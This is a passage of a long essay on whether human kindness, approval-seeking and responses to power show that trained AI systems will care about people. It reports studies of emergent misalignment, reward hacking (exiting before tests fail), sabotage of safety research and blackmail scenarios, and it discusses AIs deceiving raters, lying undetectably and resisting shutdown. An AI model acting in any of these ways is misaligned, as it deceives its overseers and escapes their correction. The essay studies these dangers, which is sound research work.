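Revenge also complicates the argument's claim about fairness. People who punish cheats even when doing so hurts them help keep everyone else honest, so a group may benefit from having some vengeful members. But this works best when the two sides have similar power, because a vengeful dictator can do far more harm than a vengeful neighbour, up to destroying a town.

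### Why people look away

People can also fail to help someone they don't dislike. Besides seeing someone as an enemy, Byrnes lists several other ways people stop feeling sympathy. You may not think about them, or you may notice them without really registering them as a person, for example by concentrating on a deformity instead of their face. You may feel that they are unimportant, or convince yourself that they are fine.

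He argues that these are more than mistakes, because each relieves the discomfort of sympathy, and people tend to drift towards whichever makes them feel better. On this account, sympathy can contribute to contempt. Someone who passes a homeless man every morning may begin by feeling sorry for him, then cross the road to avoid him, and eventually decide that the man must have brought it on himself.

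In the 1960s, the psychologists Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons found something similar when they had students watch a woman who seemed to be receiving painful shocks for mistakes in a learning task. Students who expected her suffering to continue thought less of her character than students who had been able to end it. Later experiments gave inconsistent results. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) combined 55 results, reported further experiments, and concluded that people disparage innocent victims more when the situation has a stronger emotional effect on them. Byrnes's account predicts this, but so does Lerner's, in which people blame victims so that they can keep believing the world is fair.

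Other people's reactions can make looking away even more attractive. Byrnes discusses what the blogger Jai named the "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics", in which people blame those who get involved with a problem without completely solving it, but not those who never went near it. Byrnes suggests that we judge whether someone would help us by watching how they act around people who are suffering. Someone who gives a suffering person a little help and then calmly goes home looks uncaring, but we can't judge someone who was abroad at the time. If he is right, someone who mainly wants to look kind has a reason to avoid problems too big to fix.

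### Experiments with power

Historical examples can't easily show whether power makes people worse, since ruthless people may be more likely to seek it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by assigning power at random. They used a version of the dictator game in which business students in Switzerland divided real money between themselves and one or more followers, who had no say. These were the payoffs in their second experiment, in points:

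| Choice | Leader | With one follower | With three followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 70 | 70 each |
| Generous | 90 | 90 | 90 each |
| Selfish | 150 | 10 | 50 each |
| Very selfish | 250 | Not available | 10 each |

Each selfish choice reduced the followers' total payoff by more than it raised the leader's. The first experiment had similar payoffs, and each of its 162 leaders made one decision. The estimated chance of a selfish choice was 39 percent for leaders with one follower and no very selfish option. It was 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with the very selfish option added, and 78 percent with both.

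In the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent said the leader should take the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone this result. The leaders then made 15 decisions. Partway through, 72 of the 168 leaders received two more followers, and later gained the very selfish option as well. Among leaders who had said beforehand that the selfish option was wrong, 47 percent of those with little power never took it during the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power. Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at first, but gaining power still made them behave worse.

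The experiment shows that ordinary people will break a rule they have just endorsed when the temptation grows. It is less clear that power itself changed them. With one follower, the selfish choice took 60 points from that person, but with three followers it took 20 points from each. A leader whose concern for others stayed the same might find it easier to harm three people a little than one person a lot. The very selfish option also offered a bigger prize.

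Even the leaders with little power completely controlled their follower's payment, so the experiment didn't compare people who could be stopped with people who couldn't. Leaders in both groups were anonymous and lost their power when they left the room. The experiment that would matter most would give one person lasting, unchecked control over others, and nobody can ethically run it.

Personality may matter as much as the situation. In several studies, *Cheating at the Top* found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than power did. The paper predicts that power and misconduct will be most closely linked where people compete for positions, and less so where they take turns. Bendahan and colleagues reported that power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone. A much larger study, *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*,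 found no link between testosterone and how much people shared in a dictator game, although it didn't vary their power.

In another experiment, described in the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, researchers told 206 people that they had the best leadership score and made half of them the boss of a group task. They concluded that power can corrupt people by making them more narcissistic. If so, power changes how people see themselves as well as what they can get away with, but briefly being the boss of a group task is very different from ruling a country.

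### Fear of getting caught

People may behave well because they might get caught, or because they would be ashamed of themselves even if nobody found out. A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose someone would gain *G* by breaking a promise. They have a chance *p* of getting caught, which would cost them *C* in punishment and shame, and breaking the promise would also cost them *P* in self-respect whether or not anyone finds out. If they simply weigh these up, they will break the promise when:

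*G* > *p* × *C* + *P*

Suppose the gain from breaking the promise is worth $1,000, getting caught would cost $50,000, and the person has no self-respect at stake. They will keep the promise as long as the chance of getting caught is above 2 percent. If they become powerful enough to reduce that chance to one in a million, the expected penalty falls to 5 cents. Greater power may also raise *G*, since there is more to take. Only *P* could then keep a powerful person from breaking the promise.

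In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes a dialogue in which his pessimistic and optimistic sides debate whether anything like *P* would survive in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The pessimist starts from the theory that people generally act to gain prestige, and argues that a superintelligence with the same motive could brainwash people into adoring it. The pessimist adds that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could find lies that nobody would ever detect, and then nothing would stop it from lying. On this view, Approval Reward makes people cooperate only when they have enough power to catch and shame each other.

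The optimist replies that approval also teaches people to take pride in being a certain kind of person. Some people try to live in a way that Jesus, or even a favourite cartoon character, would admire. They can't be hoping to manipulate a character who doesn't exist. The pessimist answers that such pride may still need occasional contact with real people who could object. People often behave strangely after long isolation, and rulers often behave badly when nobody can stop them.

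The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. He is not a very reassuring example, because his government held some opponents for years without trial, and he still faced elections and stronger countries. The optimist adds that even if human pride needs outside contact, engineers might find the cause and design an AI without it, but the pessimist doubts this.

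The optimist then argues that Byrnes seems to want to be honest, and that his worry about getting caught may just be how he experiences this. Byrnes worries about getting caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, yet he is hardly bothered when people think less of him for disagreeing openly, as long as he believes he is right. If he mainly feared disapproval, the open disagreement should bother him more than the lies. The distinction matters because an AI that only feared getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan for deceiving people undetected.

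Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive extreme differences in power, but that they don't arise automatically. He thinks they are less likely to develop if someone adopts a virtue to please people they admire, because seeming honest usually earns as much approval as being honest and is easier to learn. He has more hope for virtues that grow out of something the person already enjoys. He thinks his own strong dislike of confusion grew into pride in working out the truth and telling it to others. He admits that this would be a strangely convoluted way to build an honest AI. His evidence comes largely from introspection, and he has never held much power, so it can't show how he would use that power if he had it.

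### Thinking it over

A mind might also lose its kindness by reflecting on its motives. Soares, who expected empathy to depend on quirks of the human brain, argued that an AI trained to be kind would probably end up with a mix of conflicting motives. As it got better at noticing the conflicts, it would try to resolve them, and small differences in how it did so could lead to very different results.

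In one of Soares's examples, an AI notices that it is kind to a smiling person in front of its camera but not to people it can't see. It could become consistent by caring about distant people too, as most of us would hope, or by deciding that the smiling person doesn't matter either. In another, an AI is kind when it thinks about particular people but ruthless when it thinks about strategy in the abstract. It might decide that the strategy is right and remove its kindness as a mistake. Soares claims only that reflection can magnify small differences, not that any one of these stories is likely.

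The experiment with the photograph of the girl looks like a small human example. People who read a paragraph explaining that their sympathy was inconsistent gave less to the girl and no more to the millions. But reading a paragraph isn't much like years of moral thought, and the failed replication leaves some doubt that the inconsistency exists.

Reflection can also make people kinder. Small and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people decided whether to subsidise treatment for AIDS patients, some of whom they blamed for their illness. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives were less willing to help the patients they blamed. When they could concentrate, liberals helped these patients as much as the others, while conservatives still did not. Thinking led to different decisions depending on what else people valued, which supports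 Soares's claim that the result of reflection is sensitive to the starting point, but not his expectation that kindness will usually lose.

Byrnes's pessimist describes a slower danger. An AI that wants people to feel good, and also wants to respect their customs, might gradually change those customs until they allowed it to keep everyone in drugged bliss. The optimist replies that an AI with foresight would notice where this was heading, and that its respect for people would lead it to object. Byrnes thinks the problem isn't hopeless in principle, but solving it depends on getting the balance between the two motives right, and nobody knows what that balance is.

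### The widening moral circle

History seems more encouraging about reflection. The moral circle, the set of beings whose welfare someone cares about, has grown greatly in many countries. In 1792, about 390,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade, although few had ever met an enslaved person. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost the country nearly 2 percent of its national income each year for 60 years. These efforts are hard to explain if people care only about those close to them.

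It is hard to say how much of this came from innate care. Human genes can't have changed much between 1750 and 1850, so innate rewards almost certainly don't explain why abolition happened when it did. Arguments, religious movements, newspapers and elections must account for most of the timing. But they may have worked only because people already had some sympathy to appeal to. Abolitionists seem to have believed this, since they printed diagrams of people packed into a slave ship and sold medallions showing a kneeling man in chains. *Social drives 1* suggests that sympathy affects moral arguments too. When we consider a principle such as preventing suffering, we partly judge it by whether the thought feels good, and Byrnes thinks that feeling comes largely from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

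Approval can widen or narrow the circle of those we care about. Byrnes describes people who think of bees as little machines until they read a blog post or their friends start to care about bees, and then they care too. He adds that the reverse also happens. Laws make such changes last longer, because a court can protect someone whom the judge and the neighbours dislike. The circle's present size is therefore partly due to institutions that protect people even when others feel no sympathy for them.

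People excluded from others' moral concern also fought to be included. Enslaved people in Haiti defeated the French army and founded their own state in 1804, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade the British Parliament that slavery could not continue. When Parliament ended slavery, it paid £20 million to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

Animals can't rebel, vote or testify, so how people treat them is a better test of what care achieves without pressure from those who need it. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and many countries have since passed stronger ones. Yet people now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of which spend their lives in crowded sheds. Most people say they dislike cruelty to animals, but few give up much to prevent it. Someone who keeps a dog and eats factory-farmed pork usually isn't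 a deliberate hypocrite, because he doesn't think about the pig the way he thinks about a dog he knows.

### When one side is far stronger

People would depend on a much more powerful AI roughly as animals now depend on people. Some human failings would do limited harm in such an AI. If it cared as much about 2,000 people as about 200,000, it would make some terrible decisions about where to send help, but it would still want to help. Engineers might also be able to correct this failing, since a computer can easily multiply by the number of people affected.

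A narrow circle of concern would be worse in an AI than in a person. People can survive a neighbour's indifference because they have other neighbours, but they might not survive the indifference of a system that controlled their food or electricity. The rat results suggest that experience can widen the circle quickly, but an AI might instead care only about whoever it had dealt with most.

An AI that avoided the discomfort of sympathy could also be dangerous, because it would have more ways to avoid it than people have. A person can cross the road to avoid someone who is suffering, but a powerful AI might move suffering people out of sight or control the reports it received about them. It could do this while believing that everyone was well.

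Copying the human tendency to enjoy enemies' pain could produce the worst outcome, since an AI with that tendency might keep its enemies alive to suffer. It could easily come to see people who tried to correct it or shut it down as enemies. Developers therefore have good reason to follow Byrnes and leave this tendency out, if they can separate it from the rest of the human system.

Good behaviour that depends on the risk of getting caught is probably the hardest failing to deal with, because the AI would behave just like one that cared about people until they could no longer catch and punish it. In the Swiss experiment, nearly all the leaders seemed reasonable when they said what a responsible leader should do, but most of those who then gained power went against what they had said at least once, though their followers lost only a few dollars and the experiment ended the same day.

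## Whether the inference carries over to neural networks

Human childhood can guide AI developers only if training a neural network is enough like it. The argument's fourth premise is that gradient descent resembles the process that makes people care about others, or improves on it. The parts of the two processes match up roughly like this:

| In people | In AI training | Main difference | Effect on the argument |
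|---|---|---|---|
| Innate reward circuits | RLHF rewards | RLHF predicts what adults prefer and scores only what the AI does | Mixed: the target is richer, but an AI can score well by fooling the raters |
| Learning within a lifetime | Gradient descent | Developers can inspect and change every weight and repeat their experiments | Helps the claim that AI training is better, but makes human results a weaker guide |
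| Upbringing and culture | Pretraining text | The model learns human concepts from text, before any reward and without living among people | Helps the model understand care, but may not make it care |
| Human peers | Users, overseers and other AIs | Children grow up among people much like themselves | Mostly hurts, because an AI's nearest equals may be other AIs |

### Reading and editing every weight

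Belrose claims that AI training improves on childhood because developers have direct access to the network they train. Parents can't see what is going on in a child's brain, and even neuroscientists can record only a tiny fraction of its neurons at once. Developers can read and change every weight in a network, so Belrose calls networks "white boxes" and brains "black boxes". This is why she says "we are the innate reward system", comparing developers to that system rather than to parents.

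She also argues that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick. If an AI were secretly planning to kill its developers, training would repurpose the connections involved, because the plan does nothing to raise the AI's scores.

This doesn't follow from access alone. Gradient descent doesn't change a weight that matters only in situations that never come up in training, because that weight has no effect on the training loss. A plan to behave well until nobody is watching also produces good behaviour during training, so the updates might strengthen it. Belrose answers that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that scores well, and that a secret plot adds complexity. In a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Sam Marks didn't think anyone understood this tendency well enough for it to count as strong evidence.

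Byrnes accepts that developers can read and adjust every weight, but points out that they often can't explain what they read. Aeroplane designers can probably work out fairly quickly why a plane keeps pitching left in thin air, but he thinks it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model keeps answering "apple" where "banana" would do as well. Kaj Sotala expected researchers to have good tools for such questions in less than ten years, but until they do, access to the weights doesn't tell developers what goals the network has learned.

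Byrnes also observed that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Belrose asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to erase every secret desire. The question is fair, but it weakens her example, because a reward system that leaves secret desires in place isn't evidence that direct access removes them. Byrnes guesses that the brain adjusts desires with a much cruder method than gradient descent. If so, Belrose may be right that AI training is better at removing secret desires, but human childhood doesn't show that it is.

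Her case is stronger on experiments. Developers can return an AI to an earlier state, cut its reasoning short or make it explain itself in words. They can also train the same network twice with different rewards, which is impossible with a child. This lets them choose a value in advance and test whether a reward produces it, as the mouse experimenters did with flavours.

Such tests are less informative about an AI that keeps learning on the job, the kind Byrnes expects. Sotala answered that someone who had studied him closely for a year could still predict his behavior fairly well after he read the morning newspaper. Byrnes agreed but was more worried about changes over several years.

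### What the reward measures

Byrnes pointed out that RLHF targets adult preferences, not the innate drives behind them. Suppose a woman has come to love black coffee, although her innate rewards penalize bitterness. A reward model trained on her choices would score coffee highly but contain nothing about how she came to like it, so RLHF is in effect an attempt to instil the acquired taste directly.

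This could work better than starting from innate drives, since it skips many stages where something might go wrong. But we can't tell from human childhood whether it does, because no child learns this way.

Marks worried that such rewards favour answers that look good to evaluators over answers that are good. A model might learn to introduce subtle errors that raters miss, or to tamper with the sensors they rely on. He added that even if networks find human values easy to learn, this doesn't help much when the reward is consistently higher for something else.

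Suppose that raters give 1 point to an answer that looks right, 0.3 points to an honest "I don't know", and nothing to an answer they can see is wrong. The model doesn't know the answer to a question, so it can either admit this or bluff. If raters catch a bluff with probability *c*, the average scores are:

Admit it: 0.3

Bluff: (1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × 0 = 1 − *c*

In this invented case, training favours honesty only if raters catch more than 70 percent of bluffs (*c* > 0.7). They might manage this with a weak model but fail with a more capable one that makes subtler mistakes. Marks thought the change could therefore come suddenly, because training starts to reward trickery only once a model is good at it. Developers could stop training before that point, but he wanted a better argument that the model's values would be good enough by then.

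Children can also get praise for only appearing to behave well, such as by pushing their toys under the bed when told to tidy up. Byrnes thinks most of them don't grow up to be ruthless cheats, because their Approval Reward also responds when they just imagine what others would think. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he considers a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever they see it follow rules. He expects the robot to end up wanting to be seen following rules, and to be deceptive underneath.

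Turner expected a similarly trained robot to value tidying up. His prediction differs from Byrnes's partly because they imagine the robot having different experiences. If the trainer sees everything the robot does, following the rules and being seen to follow them always occur together, so the robot could learn to want either. If the robot sometimes breaks a rule unseen and gains by it, further learning will teach it that the rule matters only when someone is looking. Human raters miss things, so Byrnes's version seems closer to what would happen to an AI that keeps learning for a long time.

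### Language models and brain-like learners

The comparison with childhood also depends on what kind of AI developers build. A language model that has finished pretraining outputs the text it predicts will come next. A child can't imitate her mother this directly, because predicting the sound of a word is different from moving her own mouth to say it. Byrnes says the child imitates her mother because she wants to, whereas the model needs no such desire. Sotala thought this overstated the difference. He gave the example of police officers who expect a shootout so strongly that they fire after the suspect has surrendered, acting out their prediction even though they would never have chosen to shoot.

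Language models often behave as if they had Approval Reward, and Byrnes thinks this is because they copy the behaviour it produced in the people who wrote their training text. A model might then be kind without having anything like the rewards that make children kind. Byrnes takes no side on whether this kindness is genuine or would survive in more powerful models. He doesn't expect language models to become fully general intelligences, though he says he may be wrong.

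He instead expects an AI that learns mainly from rewards and plans with a model of the world, as he thinks the brain does. He predicts that it would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote one into its reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do. This is a problem for the argument from human kindness, because the systems that learn most like people would need a social reward that developers can't yet supply, and language models may have picked up their kindness in a way that children don't.

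Developers can also combine the two approaches, and since 2025 they have relied more on reinforcement learning to make language models better at solving problems. Byrnes worries that someone will decide language models are safe, add open-ended reinforcement learning to make them more capable, and never check whether the original reasons still apply. His warnings about AI trained on rewards extend to language models if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. A commenter on his essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* thought rewards already matter a great deal in these models. On this view, pretraining gives a model many possible ways to behave, and reinforcement learning selects among them.

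### Growing up among equals

Marks's other objection rests on his guess that people learn to value cooperation partly because they constantly deal with others about as capable as themselves. An AI's equals would be other AIs, so if the comparison holds at all, similar experience might make AIs care about each other and not about people.

The rats raised with another strain mostly ignored their own, which gives this some support. But the same result suggests a remedy, because an AI trained among people might come to favour them. Today's language models learn from text that people wrote and then from people's ratings, which is closer to growing up among people than among machines. That could change as AIs increasingly work with copies of themselves.

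Marks's guess also leaves out much of family life. Parents are far more capable than their baby, and they come to care about her even though she can't cooperate with them or punish them. So care doesn't require equality. Equality may matter more for fairness and keeping promises, since equals can retaliate against people who cheat them.

People also enforce rules on one another. Byrnes argues that no set of laws could withstand everyone looking for ways around it. A burglar alarm is useless if the company that installed it is working with burglars and the judge has taken a bribe. He estimates that institutions survive because something like 99 percent of people want to follow norms and punish those who break them. If powerful AIs lacked that motive, people could not rely on other AIs to keep a dishonest one in check, as honest neighbours and officials do in human societies.

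### Other ways to do the work of kindness

Soares has a more basic reason to doubt that training would produce kindness. Our kind ancestors presumably had more children because others trusted them and formed alliances with them. But he thinks partly adopting other people's aims is only one way to earn trust. A person could instead have a long record of honest dealing. An AI might let its partners inspect its reasoning, or two AIs might merge into one so that neither could betray the other. If a company could confirm from an AI's code that the AI would honour a contract, it wouldn't need the AI to care about the company.

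People who expect training to produce kindness can point out that psychopathy has not become the norm among humans. People are fairly good at noticing when someone wants to make a deal but doesn't care about them, and those who get caught lose out. This suggests that actually caring is a good strategy among humans. But it works partly because people find it hard to fake feelings for years and can't prove their intentions by letting others inspect their minds, and an AI need not have either limitation.

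Soares also argues that human kindness has many specific details. People adopt some of a friend's aims but not others, are patient for a while, object to some kinds of cheating more than others, and grow close to some people but only tolerate others. A mind in which these details were different might have something that did a similar job but that we would not call kindness. Soares compares people who know only human minds to someone who knows only horses and assumes that any powerful vehicle would be good to eat.

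One reviewer of the shard theory essays agreed with Soares that kindness would not appear by default, but thought he made too much of our evolutionary history, since it matters only through the brains it produced. Researchers who understood how those brains produce kindness could copy the mechanism without copying DNA or slow neurons, and without repeating evolution's search. If empathy turns out to need shared machinery for modelling oneself and others, they could design an AI to have it. The reviewer expected AI developers to adopt some of the brain's shortcuts anyway, because those shortcuts are efficient. The reviewer thought the hard part was getting an AI to care about other agents at all, and did not want to reproduce everyday human niceness in detail.

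Human social instincts are a good argument against the claim that kindness in AI is impossible, but nobody yet understands the mechanism behind them well enough to copy it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, challenged Soares on how rare kindness is likely to be. He asked whether AI would have even enough of it to make a trivial effort on behalf of weaker beings. People seem willing to devote more than a millionth of their resources to helping weaker creatures get what they want, so he saw little reason to be confident that AI would devote a million times less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had listed about ten accidents of human history that made us kind, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to understand each other. Christiano replied that so many separate causes make kindness look less like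 a fluke, because other minds could have causes of their own.

Whether he is right depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten, and a new kind of mind has an independent 50 percent chance of having each:

If any one is enough: chance of some kindness = 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9 percent

If all ten are necessary: chance of kindness = 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1 percent

Christiano thinks the causes mostly add up, as in the first case. Soares's settings are closer to the second, since a mind with great sympathy but a strange idea of what counts as cheating might still be dangerous. Both may therefore be right, because some concern for others could be common even if the kind that people could safely live under is rare.

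Soares replied that people don't simply help weaker creatures get what they want. He thinks that if we met a young alien species, we would want to teach it about friendship instead of granting its wishes. An AI might interfere in the same way, guided by an ideal that we don't share. Christiano's position offers little reassurance either, since he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent and regarded even a takeover that spared everyone as a grave decision.

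### Human concepts and reliable refusal

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and Yudkowsky argued more broadly that current methods will give AIs a complex mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence pursuing those drives would leave nothing that people value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied in an essay he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic.

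Carlsmith's first point is that a language model learns what people mean by honesty and harm during pretraining, before developers begin to reward it for being honest and harmless. Because the model already has those concepts when its motives form, he thinks the motives are more likely to use them. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes.

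Developers avoid the puzzle about Anna because they can wait until the network has a concept before choosing a reward. But a model can understand honesty without being motivated to be honest, just as many people with psychopathy know which acts others consider wrong without caring much. Carlsmith acknowledges this gap, and thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look strange if we really understood them.

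He also argues that safety may not require an AI to care about people as a good person does. If an AI is going to reshape the world according to its values, a small mistake in those values could be catastrophic. Developers could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses harmful options, such as resisting shutdown. It would need to refuse reliably only in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He compares this to photo-sorting software, which can be reliable enough to use even though it sometimes makes mistakes no person would make.

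Carlsmith wants AIs to refuse to commit harmful acts, even when committing one would reduce the total number. An honest witness, for example, won't lie in court today even if telling the truth will somehow lead her to tell five lies next year. He notes that even an AI with perfect human values might take over if it judged that it could then do more good, so an AI's care for people would not be enough to keep them in control.

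An AI can still look for ways around its refusals. Suppose a company tells an AI to make as much money as possible without lying. The AI may find statements that are strictly true but badly mislead customers, and if the company forbids those too, the AI may find another loophole. The harder it pursues profit, the more thoroughly it searches for loopholes. Carlsmith considers this a real danger, particularly for an AI with many possible routes to power. He hopes that refusals combined with outside restrictions will be enough for AIs of intermediate ability, which could then help researchers find something better. Relying on strange motives to restrain AIs smarter than people seems extremely dangerous to him.

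If he is right, developers may need less than the argument from human kindness is meant to establish. Human evidence would still be useful, but the relevant evidence would be about how reliably people refuse to do something they have ruled out. The Swiss experiment with power is discouraging here, since many leaders took an option they had called wrong beforehand. But a developer can train refusals directly and test them far more often than anyone could test a business student.

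### Hinton's maternal instincts

Others want to build a social instinct into AI deliberately. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed at the Ai4 conference in August 2025 that tech companies give AI models "maternal instincts". According to Rogelberg (2025), he thinks people should stop trying to dominate AI and relate to it as a baby does to its mother. Hinton expects any capable AI agent to pursue survival and more control, because both help with almost any goal. He therefore doubts that people can keep a more intelligent system obedient. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother.

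A mother's care for her baby is a well-chosen human example because the baby can neither repay nor punish her. She could easily neglect it, yet most mothers don't. Many other examples, such as cooperation between neighbours, involve people with roughly equal power. According to ABC 17 News, Hinton also argued that most caring AI mothers would not want to remove their instinct, because they would not want people to die. The father who refused the pill reasoned in much the same way. But the same reasoning would lead an AI with bad values to protect those values, so it helps only if the instinct is right to begin with.

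Maternal care is also selective. Mothers usually put their own children well ahead of other people's, and an AI with a similar instinct might devote itself to its owner or to one country. It would also need a cue to recognize its children, and such cues can mislead, as they do when reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick. TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"* reported that Hinton admitted the technical details were unclear but urged researchers to start work on them.

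The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called Hinton's idea of giving AI maternal instincts the wrong way to frame the problem. She wants AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her objection points to a weakness in the idea that babies control their mothers. A baby's crying can get her mother out of bed, but the mother decides what the baby eats and holds her still for a vaccination. Children also grow up and take over these decisions, but people might stay dependent on a superintelligent AI forever. An AI with maternal instincts might keep everyone safe but never let them decide anything important.

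Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, preferred building cooperative relationships between people and AI instead of trying to instil human values. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic to Hinton. He said he had long proposed something similar, in which engineers would build fixed objectives into an AI, including submission to people and empathy, that would work as instincts do in animals.

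### Writing a social reward

Byrnes gives LeCun credit for having a proposal about rewards at all, but considers it fundamentally flawed. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend only a few paragraphs on what to reward. Yet a tiny change in the reward can have an enormous effect. A program that gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing becomes an expert at winning, but it would become an expert at losing if the programmer swapped the two numbers.

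The difficulty is finding a reward that leads an AI to care about people. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the AI visibly does or on the state of the world, and he thinks nearly all existing rewards are of this kind. A behaviorist penalty for lying can apply only when someone detects the lie, so it also penalizes getting caught. He expects a capable AI to learn to avoid getting caught.

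He thinks human social rewards avoid this problem because they respond to thoughts. In *Reward Function Design*, he imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a series of buttons and promises that nobody will ever know if he presses them. The first would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV. A later one would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens to get his wife a small bubble tea. He would press the first but not the later one, however many buttons he had already pressed without punishment. He explains that the secret act still has a consequence for him, because he knows what he has done and his innate reward responds to that knowledge.

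To copy this, developers would need a system that reads an AI's thoughts and bases rewards on them. Belrose's point about access suggests that they could build one, since they, unlike neuroscientists, can record everything that happens in the network. But the earlier calculation about bluffing would then apply to thoughts as well, with *c* as the chance that the system recognises a dishonest one. If the system misses too many dishonest thoughts, training will favour thoughts that it misreads.

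Even humans may be able to fool their own social instincts. A commenter on Byrnes's essay about Approval Reward described replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a type of fictional character they chose. The commenter had been extremely selfless, but then began to feel proud of doing things that benefited themselves. This is one person's self-report, but an AI that could edit its imagined audience might do the same much more thoroughly.

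A developer must also decide how long the reward should keep shaping the AI's desires. If learning continues indefinitely, the desires may fit the reward too closely, including its mistakes. For example, an AI that gets its reward from human feedback might kidnap people's families to force them to give it good ratings. If learning stops early, the desires may be too rough to rely on in new situations. Byrnes has no general solution. When people avoid addictive drugs, their learned values overrule what their innate reward would favour. That is good for them, but if an AI's learned values overruled its reward in the same way, a programmer who relied on the reward to control the AI would lose that control.

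He strongly doubts that Approval Reward would work in an AI, partly because the AI would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Speed alone could make a large difference. To an AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person, a parent's ten-second reply would seem to take almost three hours, and the AI could learn a great deal while it waited, without anyone approving or objecting.

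## What trained AI systems show so far

Nobody has raised an AI in a human family, but developers can check what the many language models they have trained learned. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose predicted that training would produce "the obvious values", meaning the ones a psychologist would attribute to the AI after watching it during training. She wrote in a comment that an AI has internalised a goal if it keeps pursuing that goal in new situations. We can therefore test her prediction by comparing the values an observer would have inferred from a model's training with how the model behaved elsewhere.

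A model that passes this test may still not care about anyone. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text by and about considerate people, so its considerate answers may come mostly from imitating them rather than from any reward. Failures are easier to interpret, because a model that readily harms people once the setting changes probably didn't have robust care for them, however kind it seemed in training.

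### Narrow training that spreads

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

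An observer who watched this training would probably have concluded that the model was a careless programmer. Experts surveyed before the result was published did not expect it either, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a later paper on the same effect. This counts against Belrose's prediction, at least if the observer has to guess in advance.

The hostile answers make more sense in hindsight, because someone who quietly leaves holes in a customer's software usually means harm, and the model's other answers suited that kind of person. Betley and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning a model on the same code and changing only the requests, so that users asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. This model did not become hostile. Belrose could reply that a good psychologist would have considered the programmer's apparent motive as well as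 the code. That may be true, but a developer needs to know which motive the training implies before running it.

The effect is also hard to predict in detail. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it as broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. They recorded a network's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training, and found that this activity could help predict how badly the network would answer each question afterwards. No psychologist could make such a prediction by watching the model's behaviour, so the result gives some support to Belrose's claim that access to a network's internals is valuable.

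### Learning to cheat

Rewards can have the same effect as bad examples. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. One cheat made the program exit before any test could fail. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of research on this kind of cheating, lists cooperation with malicious goals and pretending to be aligned among the results. When MacDiarmid's team asked the model to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time.

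They then repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting. Similarly, a boy who tackles his friends in the school corridor is learning to attack people, but one who tackles them during a rugby match is not, even though both may enjoy it.

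Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that a correct program would fail and only a cheat would pass. They then measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another AI probed for bad behaviour, and two came from stories in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, but those that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

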